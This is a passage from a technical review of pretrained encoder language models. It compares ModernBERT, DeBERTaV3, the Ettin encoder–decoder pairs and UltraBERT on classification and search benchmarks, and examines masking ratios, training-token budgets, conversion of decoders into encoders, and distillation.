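DeBERTaV3's lead over ModernBERT is much larger than the variation between random seeds on four tasks, but within that variation on PAWS-X. ModernBERT clearly beats the RoBERTa-type model on XNLI, PAWS-X and question answering, and ties with it on CLS reviews and named-entity recognition. On CLS, the best and worst of the three models differ by about six reviews in a thousand, which few developers would notice.

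Each design had only one pretraining run, but chance in pretraining is unlikely to explain the 1.5-point gap on XNLI. When Zhong and colleagues pretrained BERT repeatedly, the standard deviation of MNLI accuracy between runs was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### What the accuracy cost

Training ModernBERT on a trillion tokens took about 1,300 GPU hours. The RoBERTa-type model took 2,100, and the DeBERTaV3-type model took 2,700 for just over a quarter as much text. The DeBERTaV3-type model therefore used between seven and eight times as many GPU hours per token as ModernBERT. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of this difference to FlashAttention and unpadding, which nobody had yet implemented for DeBERTa. Some of the speed gap therefore comes from missing software and could shrink.

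ModernBERT trained on more text than DeBERTaV3 but used less than half the computing time. With the same 2,700 hours, it could have trained on about 2 trillion tokens and might have scored higher, since its question-answering score was still rising slowly late in training. Antoun and colleagues did not test this, but their other results make it doubtful that more training would have closed the gap. After another 250 billion tokens of training to extend the model to long texts, its question-answering score was 81.68 and its XNLI score 82.85, slightly lower than before.

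Better training text also did little to improve results. The team trained a second ModernBERT for 1 trillion tokens on a deduplicated French corpus more than three times the size of the first. They filtered this corpus with a classifier trained on quality ratings from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The second ModernBERT reached its plateau sooner, but its final scores of 83.66 on XNLI, 95.04 on CLS and 81.11 on question answering differ from the first one's by no more than seed variation could explain.

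The researchers suggest that extra data may bring diminishing returns, or that the benchmarks may be saturated, meaning too easy to separate good models. Saturation is plausible for CLS, where all the models score about 95%. It explains the XNLI and question answering results poorly, because those tests clearly separated the DeBERTaV3-type model from ModernBERT.

ModernBERT was also harder to fine-tune. Several of its question-answering runs failed to converge, which didn't happen with the two older designs, and the final version was particularly sensitive to the learning rate. A developer who replaces an older encoder with ModernBERT and keeps the old settings may get a worse classifier than the table suggests.

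### Attention or training objective?

Antoun and colleagues attribute the older model's lead to the combination of disentangled attention and replaced token detection. Their experiment supports a claim about the two designs as a whole, but it doesn't show which feature mattered. ModernBERT and the RoBERTa-type model both learned by masked modelling, while the DeBERTaV3-type model differed from them in its attention, objective and embeddings. Training a ModernBERT with replaced token detection and a DeBERTa on the French corpus with masked modelling would have helped to separate the effects of these differences.

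An older English comparison fills part of the gap. He et al. list the MNLI accuracy of four base-size models, one for each combination of two kinds of attention and two training objectives.

| | Masked language modelling | Replaced token detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 84.3% (BERT) | 85.8% (ELECTRA) |
| Disentangled attention | 86.3% (DeBERTa) | 88.8% (DeBERTaV3 with ELECTRA's embedding sharing) |

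Disentangled attention adds 2.0 points under one objective and 3.0 under the other. Replaced token detection adds 1.5 points with standard attention and 2.5 with disentangled attention. Both features seem to help, and each adds more when the other is present. The comparison is loose because it gives one score per model with no spread between seeds, and ELECTRA's missing results on the other tests suggest that its score came from an earlier paper. It also doesn't test rotary positions, so ModernBERT's attention could be as good as DeBERTa's and its objective could be the only problem. Warner and colleagues name replaced token detection as a promising addition to their model.

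The training objective also complicates the claim that the older design learns more from less text. The DeBERTaV3-type model was trained on 275 billion tokens, and its discriminator classified each one as original or replaced. ModernBERT was trained on 1 trillion tokens but predicted only the 30% that were hidden, or about 300 billion. The two models therefore made nearly the same number of predictions, although a label of "original" or "replaced" carries less information than the identity of a missing word. The older design's data efficiency may largely come from an objective that uses every token. That efficiency is still useful to someone with little text to train on, for example in a small language.

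### Other languages

Teams working on Polish, Turkish and Finnish have built their own ModernBERTs and compared them with existing encoders, but none trained the models being compared on the same data. The Polish and Turkish studies also did not include DeBERTa, so they are relevant to the second French finding, that ModernBERT modestly outperforms the RoBERTa type, but not to its loss to DeBERTaV3.

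| | Measure | Older model | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, base | Average of 25 general tasks | 83.77 (RoBERTa) | 84.96 |
| Polish, large | Average of 25 general tasks | 86.46 (RoBERTa) | 86.46 |
| Turkish, base | Text classification, macro-F1 | 83.42 (BERT) | 83.44 |
| Finnish, base | Sentiment, macro-F1 | 95.1 (BERT) | 92.3 |
| Finnish, large | Sentiment, macro-F1 | 95.9 (BERT) | 95.1 |

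Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for the newer design in *Polish ModernBERT*. Their base model beat the Polish RoBERTa by an average of 1.2 points across 25 tasks, with five seeds per task. They chose their pretraining recipe using validation scores on KLEJ, a Polish benchmark made up of nine of those tasks, which could have inflated the new model's average. But the gain on KLEJ was only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the overall gain came from the other sixteen tasks. Among the large models, ModernBERT scored no better but took about half as long per text.

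The Turkish tie is more surprising, because the newer model had much more training text. In *TabiBERT*, Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues (2025) trained on a corpus of 87 billion tokens, about twenty times the size of the one behind BERTurk, the standard Turkish BERT. Their model led BERTurk by 1.6 points on average over eight kinds of task, but almost three quarters of that lead came from question answering. Another older model, YTU-Cosmos-BERT, scored higher than both on text classification, at 84.25. These small gaps deserve little weight, because the team fine-tuned with one seed. The classification score also weights each dataset by the size of its test set, so a single collection of product reviews makes up 94% of it. The newer model did lead BERTurk on classifying academic texts, by 70.1 to 69.0, but that may be due more to the papers and theses in its training text than to its design.

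In Finnish, the older models outperformed ModernBERT on short texts. Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs*, trained models of six sizes, and the table gives the best variant at each of the two larger sizes. A Finnish BERT with 125 million parameters equalled the best ModernBERT with 475 million on sentiment. On recognising names, it scored 82.0 and the best ModernBERT scored 72.8. In the study's English tests, the base version of DeBERTaV3 reached a macro-F1 of 60.5 on sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment, compared with 52.1 for the best ModernBERT of similar size.

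Not all of this can be blamed on the architecture. The Finnish ModernBERTs were trained on five languages and program code, with English making up only a fifth of the text, while the strongest competing models specialised in one language. Reunamo and colleagues also chose an unusual setting for the rotary position embeddings to help with long texts, and they suspect that it blurs the difference between neighbouring words, which would especially hurt name recognition. Each model was fine-tuned on only 1,024 examples, so the results are weak evidence about projects with many more labels.

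The multilingual results are another reason not to choose a model by its release date. XLM-RoBERTa appeared in 2019, and EuroBERT and mmBERT in 2025. On the 25 general Polish tasks, the large XLM-RoBERTa (560 million parameters) averaged 84.98, ahead of mmBERT (307 million) at 82.83 and EuroBERT (610 million) at 81.08. The Polish team used a learning rate that it had tested on its own large models, which may have been a poor fit for the newer models. But Reunamo and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each model and found a similar gap on Finnish sentiment, with 95.2 for the large XLM-RoBERTa and 90.3 for mmBERT.

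On long documents, however, ModernBERT did better. Perełkiewicz and colleagues compared versions of ModernBERT and RoBERTa that both accept 8,192 tokens on five Polish long-document tasks, mostly involving legal cases. ModernBERT averaged 77.15 against RoBERTa's 67.47 at base size, and 78.49 against 75.88 at large size. The largest gap was in predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court had found violated, where base ModernBERT scored 65.3 and base RoBERTa 41.3. Much of RoBERTa's difficulty with that task may be specific to the base model, since the large RoBERTa scored 65.3. The documents are machine translations from English, and only a sample of them was checked.

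A model doesn't always need to read all of a long text to classify it. The first page of a law, for example, is often enough to identify its subject. The Polish team also tested ModernBERT on four ordinary datasets with many long texts, including film reviews and European Union laws. Raising the model's limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved the average score on these by less than one point, compared with about five points on the tasks designed for long documents.

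## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters

Most new language models are decoders, so a developer who wants a newer or larger model will usually get one. To find out whether decoders are worse at classification, Weller and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the company LightOn trained encoders and decoders that were otherwise alike, and released the pairs as Ettin in July 2025.

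### The Ettin suite

The suite has six pairs of models, with roughly 17, 32, 68, 150 and 400 million and 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, training text and learning rate, and differ only in attention and training objective. The encoder has two-way attention and learns by masked modelling, with 30% of tokens hidden for most of the run and 15% at the end. The decoder has one-way attention and learns by causal modelling.

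The models follow ModernBERT's general design and were trained on open collections of web pages, program code, scientific papers, forum posts and books. Five of the pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The billion-parameter pair trained on only about 667 billion because the team lacked the computing time for more.

The training recipe seems to have worked for both encoders and decoders, which matters because the comparison would mean little if it suited one much better than the other. The 150M encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT-base. The 1B decoder averaged 59.0 on ten tests commonly used for decoders, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

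### Why it can help to see later words

Suppose a system sorts news reports into "finance" and "natural disasters", and has to classify this one:

> The bank collapsed after three days of rain

Until the last word, this could easily be about a failed lender. In an encoder, the process might go roughly like this:

1. Every token enters the network with the same vector it has in any other sentence. The vector for "bank" fits both a lender and a riverside.
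2. In the first layers, attention lets "bank" and "collapsed" draw on "rain". Their vectors move away from insolvency and towards earth and water.
3. In later layers, the other tokens draw on these improved vectors.
4. The classification layer receives a set of vectors that nearly all fit a report about flood damage.

In a decoder, the vector for "bank" can use context only from "The", and the vector for "collapsed" only from "The bank". "Rain" can't affect either vector, no matter how many layers the network has, so both may be closer to the financial meaning. The decoder can still produce the right label because the vector for "rain" can use the whole sentence. But it has to do all the reinterpretation at that last position, using vectors for "bank" and "collapsed" that were computed without "rain". A larger decoder has more layers and longer vectors for this, which may be why size makes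 up for some of the disadvantage.

The restriction should matter more when the input has two parts. In MNLI, the model checks a second sentence against the first, but a decoder has to compute its vectors for the first sentence without using the second.

*Just Pass Twice* (2026) describes a way around the restriction when labelling individual words, whose meaning often depends on what comes after them. The system gives a decoder the same text twice in a row and uses only the vectors from the second copy, where each token can draw on the whole of the first copy. This doubles the amount of text the decoder has to process.

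### Encoders and decoders on MNLI

Weller and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on MNLI, with these results:

| | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5% | 77.6% | 1.9 |
| 32M | 83.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| 68M | 87.0% | 83.9% | 3.1 |
| 150M | 89.2% | 85.6% | 3.6 |
| 400M | 91.3% | 88.2% | 3.1 |
| 1B | 91.8% | 89.9% | 1.9 |

The encoder scored higher than the decoder at every size. The 68M, 150M and 400M encoders also each beat the next larger decoder, with the 150M encoder scoring 89.2 and the 400M decoder 88.2. If decoder scores rise steadily between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, a decoder would need about 700 million to reach 89.2, more than four times as many as the encoder. Size mattered more among the smallest models, where the 32M decoder scored 0.9 points higher than the 17M encoder.

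The encoders' leads are unlikely to be due to chance. MNLI has almost 10,000 test examples, so the standard error of a gap between two models is at most about 0.45 points at these accuracies, and seed noise adds a few tenths. The 150M encoder's one-point lead over the 400M decoder is not conclusive by itself, but when the models are the same size, the encoder always leads, and by much more.

The 1-billion-parameter encoder and decoder had only a third as much training text as the other pairs. This probably hurt the encoder more, because masked modelling trains on fewer predictions per sentence. The encoder's smaller lead at this size therefore doesn't show that the difference fades as models grow.

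A more serious weakness is that the team compared the decoders with the encoders on only one GLUE task, MNLI. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested three tasks, and the size of the masked models' lead depended heavily on the task. The table gives accuracy for models trained with 40% masking and for causal models of the same size.

| | 610M, masked | 610M, causal | 1B, masked | 1B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
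| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.4% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 87.0% | 84.1% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.6% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 71.9% |

On film reviews, the encoders' lead is within the uncertainty from fine-tuning seeds. It is large only on the two tasks where the model must compare two texts, which fits the explanation above. A developer who sorts single short texts by sentiment may therefore lose very little by using a decoder of the same size.

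The MNLI gaps in this table probably exaggerate the causal models' handicap. The team fine-tuned every model with two-way attention, which the causal ones had never used before. They also limited fine-tuning to 1,000 steps of 32 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI's training set, so the causal models had little time to adjust. This could explain why the causal 1B model did worse on MNLI than the causal 610M one. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with two finished decoders, Google's Gemma3-270M and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, whose scores on the multilingual XNLI fell when two-way attention was switched on only for fine-tuning.

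### How much each doubling in size adds

The Ettin encoders' GLUE averages rise with every increase in size, but by less and less. The sizes are not evenly spaced, so the fairest measure is the gain per doubling of parameters,

(score₂ − score₁) / log₂(N₂/N₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the parameter counts of the smaller and the larger model. Going from 149 to 395 million parameters, for example, is 1.41 doublings. The score rose by 1.9 points, or 1.4 per doubling.

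| | GLUE average | Gain | Gain per doubling | Gain per doubling, embeddings excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.2 | | | |
| 32M | 83.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 68M | 87.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 150M | 88.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 400M | 90.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1B | 91.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last column leaves out the embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. They make up 12.9 million of the smallest encoder's 16.8 million parameters, and the rest of the network, which does the computing, more than triples between the first two sizes. By this measure the early gains look less striking, but the decline is still clear.

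Gains inevitably shrink somewhat as scores approach 100, but these also shrink as a share of the remaining shortfall. Each doubling in size removed about 22% of that shortfall between the two smallest encoders, but only about 6% between the two largest. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Zhong and colleagues judged about a tenth of ordinary MNLI labels wrong or debatable, so a model with 92% accuracy may not have much room for improvement. The gain between the two largest encoders also understates the benefit of size, because the 1B encoder was trained on only 667 billion tokens, and Park and colleagues found that encoders keep improving until about 1 to 2 trillion.

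BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base but averages only 0.5 points more on GLUE, 85.2 against 84.7. The 68M Ettin encoder averages 87.2. Among these encoders, a newer recipe raised the average much more than enlarging the old model did.

### Older encoders that match the new ones

An older encoder sometimes scores higher than a newer one of similar size. MiniLM L12, a 33-million-parameter encoder from 2020, averages 84.6 on GLUE, while the 32-million-parameter Ettin encoder averages 83.5. On MNLI, MiniLM leads by 2.2 points.

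MiniLM's developers used distillation, training the small model to imitate a larger pretrained encoder by reproducing its attention scores. These scores gave it more detailed guidance than hidden words alone can provide. Weller and colleagues didn't use distillation, and they suggest this is why their smallest models improved less on older ones than their larger models did. But MiniLM also has 21 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with about 12 million for the Ettin encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

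TinyBERT, another distilled model, is closer in size to its Ettin counterpart, with 14 million parameters to Ettin's 17 million. It scored 80.9 on MNLI, while the Ettin encoder scored 79.5. TinyBERT's GLUE average is 2.2 points lower, but only because it did very poorly on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its average on the other seven tasks is slightly higher than Ettin's.

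Among the largest encoders, an older DeBERTa with 885 million parameters scored 91.7 on MNLI, almost the same as the 1B Ettin encoder's 91.8. DeBERTa is 0.9 points behind on the GLUE average, but nearly all of that gap comes from RTE (entailment) and MRPC (paraphrase), which have only a few hundred test examples each. On the other six tasks, the two models differ by less than 0.1 points on average. The Ettin paper reports the best score from 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings for each model and task, which inflates results most on small, noisy tasks like RTE and MRPC.

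### Turning a decoder into an encoder

It would be convenient if a little extra training could turn a good decoder into a good encoder. The Ettin pairs allow a direct test of this, which Weller and colleagues call cross-objective training:

1. Take a finished decoder and let its tokens draw on both sides of the text.
2. Train it on another 50 billion tokens with 15% of them hidden. The model predicts each hidden token from the vector of the token before it, since that is the vector a decoder already uses to predict what comes next.
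3. Fine-tune the result on MNLI and compare it with the encoder that had used masked modelling from the start.

They also did the reverse, training finished encoders to predict the next token. At the billion-parameter size, both conversions used about a third as many tokens.

| MNLI accuracy | Encoder | Encoder, then causal training | Decoder | Decoder, then masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
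| 17M | 79.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| 32M | 83.4% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| 68M | 87.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 150M | 89.2% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| 400M | 91.3% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| 1B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% |

The extra training did not close the gap. It changed the decoders' scores by half a point or less at the four smaller sizes and lowered them slightly at the two larger ones. Encoders got worse after causal training but still beat the converted decoders at every size, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. The long first stage of training evidently mattered more for MNLI than the short second one.

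Although the conversion did not help on MNLI, it helped on a search task, finding passages that answer a query. The converted 400M decoder scored 41.4, up from 39.9 and most of the way to the encoder's 42.2.

One likely reason is that the second stage was short. With 15% of 50 billion tokens hidden, a converted decoder made 7.5 billion masked predictions, compared with about 590 billion for the matching encoder.

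### The opposite result at 100 billion tokens

In the same month, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reported that switching from causal to masked training partway through produces a better classifier than masked training throughout. Every model in this test had 610 million parameters and trained for 42,000 steps in total, and only the point of the switch varied. The averages below cover SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over five fine-tuning seeds.

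| Causal steps | Masked steps | Average accuracy | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 87.00 ± 0.18 | 82.59 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 87.85 ± 0.13 | 83.83 |
| 21,000 | 21,000 | 87.58 ± 0.11 | 83.28 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 87.06 ± 0.15 | 81.90 |
| 42,000 | 0 | 83.58 ± 0.17 | 75.49 |

The best result came from using about a quarter of the steps for causal training. Even the model that used three quarters of its steps for causal training did as well on average as the one trained only with masking.

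Another experiment resembles the Ettin test more closely. The team gave finished causal and masked models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, the same amount of additional masked training.

| Additional masked training | Started as masked | Started as causal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.00 | 83.58 |
| 2,000 steps (5 billion tokens) | 87.08 | 85.39 |
| 12,000 steps (28 billion tokens) | 87.61 | 87.84 |
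| 22,000 steps (52 billion tokens) | 87.47 | 88.40 |

After 52 billion tokens of extra training, the former decoder scored 0.9 points higher than a model given only masked training. In the Ettin experiment, the former decoders were well behind after almost the same amount of extra training.

These leads are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals don't account for random variation in pretraining. All the models in these two tables used 40% masking. The purely masked 610M models averaged 87.56 with 20% masking, 86.43 with 30%, 87.00 with 40% and 86.68 with 50%. This irregular pattern suggests that random variation in pretraining alone can shift the average by about half a point. The best mixed schedule leads the 40% model by 0.85 points but the 20% model by only 0.3. However, the quarter-causal schedule also led in shorter runs, by 0.6 points at 12,000 steps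 and 0.2 at 22,000, and the researchers saw the same pattern with a billion-parameter model.

Weller and colleagues replied that the result is probably an artefact of the small amount of text. A causal model learns to predict every token, so it improves faster at first. This is a big advantage at 100 billion tokens, but by 2 trillion the masked model has had time to catch up. This explanation fits the finding that causal models lead for the first 10,000 steps and then fall behind. Park and colleagues likewise argue that studies of the masking ratio that used between 10 and 100 billion tokens confused how fast a model learns with how good it eventually gets.

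Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues point out that the Ettin study tested few encoder tasks and did not vary the share of causal and masked training. The two studies contradict each other less than it seems, because the converted decoder did a third of its total training with the masked objective in the 100-billion-token experiment, but only 2.4% in the Ettin experiment. Weller and colleagues' results are good evidence that a brief conversion after very long causal training does not produce the best classifier. No Ettin model started with causal training and then used masked modelling for most of the run, so the results don't count against that approach.

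### What later studies add

Comparing two encoders pretrained on a trillion tokens or more, one with an initial phase of causal language modeling and one without, would settle the question. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, but none made this comparison.

Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, repeated the comparison in Turkish with 149-million-parameter models and only 9.4 billion tokens. They froze the models and trained just a classification layer on top. The model that started with causal training scored 1.7 points higher on entailment and 1.1 higher on product reviews, and the two were level on news categories. Because they ran only one seed, Yılmaz and colleagues treat the models as practically tied on these tests. But on a search task, the causal start roughly tripled the score. They then used the same schedule to train a full model on 237 billion tokens, and it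 averaged 77.7 on a broad Turkish benchmark. Two Turkish ModernBERTs that had used only masked training scored 77.9 and 77.6. The three models were trained on different text, but their scores show no sign of a large benefit from the causal start.

The best evidence for causal training comes from encoders that were already fully trained. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) adapted French and English ModernBERTs to medical text. One version of each model used masked training throughout. The other switched to causal training, then returned to masked training for a final stretch a tenth as long. Both versions used the same text and the same amount of computation.

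| Average macro-F1 on medical tasks | Masked only | With causal detour |
|---|---|---|
| French, base (10 billion tokens) | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, large (25 billion tokens) | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, base (10 billion tokens) | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, base (50 billion tokens) | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, large (50 billion tokens) | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Six of the eight French tasks are classification tasks, and the base model improved on all six. Most of the English tasks involve finding names and terms instead. The French results are averages over nine fine-tuning seeds, and the English results are averages over five.

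Freezing the lowest eight of the French base model's 22 layers during the causal phase lowered its average to 59.3, close to the masked-only version's. Freezing seven middle layers left it at 61.2. Causal training therefore seems to help by changing the early layers, perhaps because it corrects the model at every token.

A causal phase can thus help even an encoder already trained on a trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it helps only when training is short. But the medical text was partly new to these models, and they were trained on only 10 to 50 billion tokens of it, so they were again learning from limited data. The gain was largest in French, where the starting model had not been trained on specifically medical sources, and in the English base model it shrank from 0.5 to 0.3 points as the text increased from 10 to 50 billion tokens. Both patterns fit Weller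 and colleagues' explanation.

Boizard and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 100-billion-token study, converted trained Gemma and Qwen decoders with up to 1.7 billion parameters into encoders. Two-way attention alone lowered XNLI scores, but adding a phase of masked training on 10 billion tokens brought gains of 0.8 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen. Longer training on English text weakened some of the models' existing abilities. Gemma, for example, lost 2 points on Arabic entailment. The team recovered much of the loss by adding other languages, code and mathematics to the training text, and by averaging the converted model's parameters with those of the original decoder.

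On a multilingual set of fine-tuned tasks, the resulting 270M model matched the slightly larger encoder mmBERT-base, and the 0.6B model beat EuroBERT-610M by more than a point. This shows that a converted decoder can be as good a starting point for a classifier as some encoders of similar size, which is useful where a strong decoder already exists and nobody has trained a comparable encoder. It doesn't show that starting from a decoder is better in principle, because the comparisons were between finished models with different training data. The Ettin results cover decoders only up to a billion parameters and may not hold for fine-tuned decoders of 7 billion or more.

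## Encoders trained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens

The Ettin encoders were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. In October 2026, Park and colleagues at Korea University tested whether training on several times as many would produce better classifiers. They trained two encoders, with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.8 trillion tokens. They also varied the masking ratio, the training objective and the method of producing a small model, and combined the best choices in a pair of encoders called UltraBERT.

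### Scores level off while loss keeps falling

Both encoders were similar in design to ModernBERT and were trained with 30% of tokens hidden. At intervals, the team copied each model, finished the copy's training by lowering its learning rate to zero, and fine-tuned it on GLUE and on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering task. The loss kept falling throughout training, but the GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Scores on BEIR, a set of 15 search tasks, did not improve noticeably after the first measurement, at 275 billion tokens.

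An excessively high learning rate probably didn't cause this plateau, because the loss was still falling and every tested copy had finished training at a learning rate of zero. It did cause one in ModernBERT-large, which stalled for a few hundred billion tokens, and Warner and colleagues had to return to an earlier point in training and continue at a tenth of the rate.

Repeated text is a more serious possibility. The collection holds about 1.2 trillion distinct tokens, so the encoders went through it about seven times, and their classification scores levelled off at roughly the time the text began to repeat. Loss fell on a separate set of Wikipedia articles, but the training text also includes Wikipedia, so some of that fall may be due to memorisation.

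However, DeBERTaV3 did well with far more repetition. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps of 8,192 passages, or about 2.1 trillion tokens if every passage had the full 512. The 160 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 35 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through them about 60 times.

Park and colleagues compared successive versions of their 1.3B encoder with those of SmolLM2, a 1.7B decoder from another team, to find out whether decoders level off too. On six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, with five solved examples in the prompt, both models improved as pretraining went on. The researchers then tuned each version on about 480,000 instructions with short answers. Among the tuned versions, the encoder's accuracy levelled off with more pretraining, but the decoder's kept rising.

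This is only one decoder, and its developers trained it on different text, with more high-quality material towards the end. The test also required the models to choose an answer by its letter. Nobody fine-tuned the decoder on GLUE with a classification layer, so its GLUE scores might level off as well.

### What a training budget says about a model

In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) expected encoders to keep improving with more training data. They trained a 250-million-parameter encoder on 2.1 trillion tokens and presented it as the most extensively trained modern encoder. Meta had trained a small Llama decoder on up to 9 trillion tokens and saw no sign that its improvement was levelling off. Because encoders make fewer predictions per sentence, the team thought it reasonable that they could use at least as many tokens. The UltraBERT experiment contradicts this expectation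 for fine-tuned encoders.

A training budget of 8 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion is therefore little reason to choose one encoder over another. The difference between 100 billion and 1 trillion is more informative. Newer encoders also don't always have much larger budgets. DeBERTaV3 used 2.1 trillion tokens in 2021, about as many as ModernBERT, most of the Ettin encoders and UltraBERT.

The variety of the text matters more. When Le Breton and colleagues replaced Wikipedia and books with a much larger collection of web pages, their GLUE average rose by 3.6% with the same number of training steps. The order of the text seems to matter much less. Park and colleagues changed the mixture partway through training, as developers of decoders often do, and this barely affected the fine-tuned scores.

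### Hiding fewer words makes a better classifier

Park and colleagues next trained encoders of three sizes with masking ratios from 3% to 50%. They gave the lower ratios more text, because a model that predicts fewer tokens per sentence takes longer to level off. These are some of the results for the 150M encoder:

| Tokens hidden | Training tokens | GLUE | BEIR (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 trillion | 89.5 | 43.5 |
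| 15% | 2 trillion | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 1 trillion | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 1 trillion | 87.5 | 45.0 |

As the masking ratio rose, classification got worse at all three sizes, while search got better. The usual advice had been nearly the opposite. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that the best ratio was 15% for a model with 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. ModernBERT's developers cited that paper when they chose 30%.

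The two findings are compatible because hiding more tokens gives the model more predictions to learn from but also removes more of the context needed to make them. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by independently varying the share of tokens hidden at one time and the total share predicted. The total can be larger if training repeats the same sentence with different tokens hidden.

| Hidden | Predicted | MNLI accuracy |
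|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9% |

A higher masking ratio helped by giving the model more predictions to learn from, but hurt by hiding more of the context. In a short training run, predictions are scarce, so a high ratio can be worth the lost context. In a long run, the model gets plenty of predictions at any ratio, so the lost context becomes the main difference. Wettig and colleagues' results were already consistent with this. When they trained for more than four times as long, 40% masking did about as well as 15%.

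A simple calculation shows how quickly context disappears. Suppose the program hides "tenant" in this sentence:

> The landlord may keep the deposit only if the ____ caused the damage

The best clues are "landlord", "deposit" and "damage". If each token has a probability m of being hidden, all three remain visible with probability

(1 − m)³.

The chance that three given clues in a text all stay unmasked is 83% at a masking ratio of 6%, but only 12.5% at 50%. A model trained at the higher ratio therefore has far fewer chances to learn to combine several clues, even though the texts it will later classify are unmasked.

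The models with low ratios trained on more tokens but did not make more predictions, so extra predictions do not explain the result. Training on 5 trillion tokens at 6%, 2 trillion at 15% or 1 trillion at 30% gives 300 billion predictions in each case, and the 50% model made 500 billion. However, the models with high ratios stopped at 1 trillion tokens, the lower end of the range in which scores level off, so a little more training might have narrowed the gap.

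It is less clear why search benefits from heavy masking. Models trained with heavy masking produce vectors that spread over more dimensions, which could make documents easier to tell apart. When the researchers forced a model trained with 6% masking to spread its vectors more widely, its search score improved, but by less than it did from training with 50% masking, and its GLUE score fell.

### The masking ratio compared with size

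With 15% masking, the 150M encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, the 380M one 90.2 and the 1.3B one 91.8. Each doubling of parameters added 1.0 points between the first two sizes and 0.9 between the last two. The 2.0-point difference between 50% and 6% masking is therefore about as large as the gain from making the model four times larger.

Few people would choose 50% masking for a classifier, so the step from 30% to 6% is more relevant. Reducing the ratio by that step added 1.2 points, nearly as much as going from 150 to 380 million parameters. A poor masking ratio can also cancel out the benefit of a larger model. The 380M encoder trained with 50% masking scored 89.6, practically the same as the 150M encoder trained with 6%.

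Larger encoders were still better at the same ratio, and the gains shrank less than in the Ettin suite. This supports the suspicion that the largest Ettin encoder needed more training text.

### Replaced token detection with the same amount of corruption

DeBERTaV3's training objective, replaced token detection, is efficient, but that should matter less once scores have levelled off. Park and colleagues compared the objective with masked modelling after scores had levelled off, using encoders with 150M parameters.

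They also matched the share of corrupted tokens. The helper model that fills the gaps often restores the original word, so the program must hide extra tokens. If the helper restores the original a third of the time, for example, the program must hide 22.5% of the tokens to have 15% replaced. The comparison used SQuAD 2.0 and all the GLUE tasks except CoLA, the grammar test.

Replaced token detection had its largest advantage at about 15% corruption, the ratio that ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 used. The researchers suggest that a model learns more about a sentence from a plausible wrong word than from an empty gap. The advantage shrank towards 3%, where there are too few corrupted tokens for their form to matter much, and towards 50%, where the helper model has too little context to produce convincing replacements. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit for classification from ordinary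 masking at a low ratio, and avoid the poor search results of models like DeBERTaV3.

This may also help explain why ModernBERT did worse than the DeBERTaV3-type model trained on the same French text. The French ModernBERT was trained with 30% masking, and a lower ratio might have narrowed the gap.

CoLA had to be left out because it is too similar to the training exercise. In a separate test, the team took the 150M encoder trained with 50% masking and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with replaced token detection. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. The overall GLUE average therefore rose from 87.5 to 89.2, with about three quarters of the gain coming from CoLA. Most of that improvement probably won't carry over to tasks like sorting complaints or contracts.

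### Making a small encoder from a large one

A small encoder can also learn from a larger one, as MiniLM did. Park and colleagues made a 380M encoder from their 1.3B encoder in two steps:

1. **Pruning.** They ran 2,000 documents through the large model and measured how strongly each of its internal units responded. They kept the most active ones and removed the rest, which halved the length of the token vectors but left all 24 layers in place.
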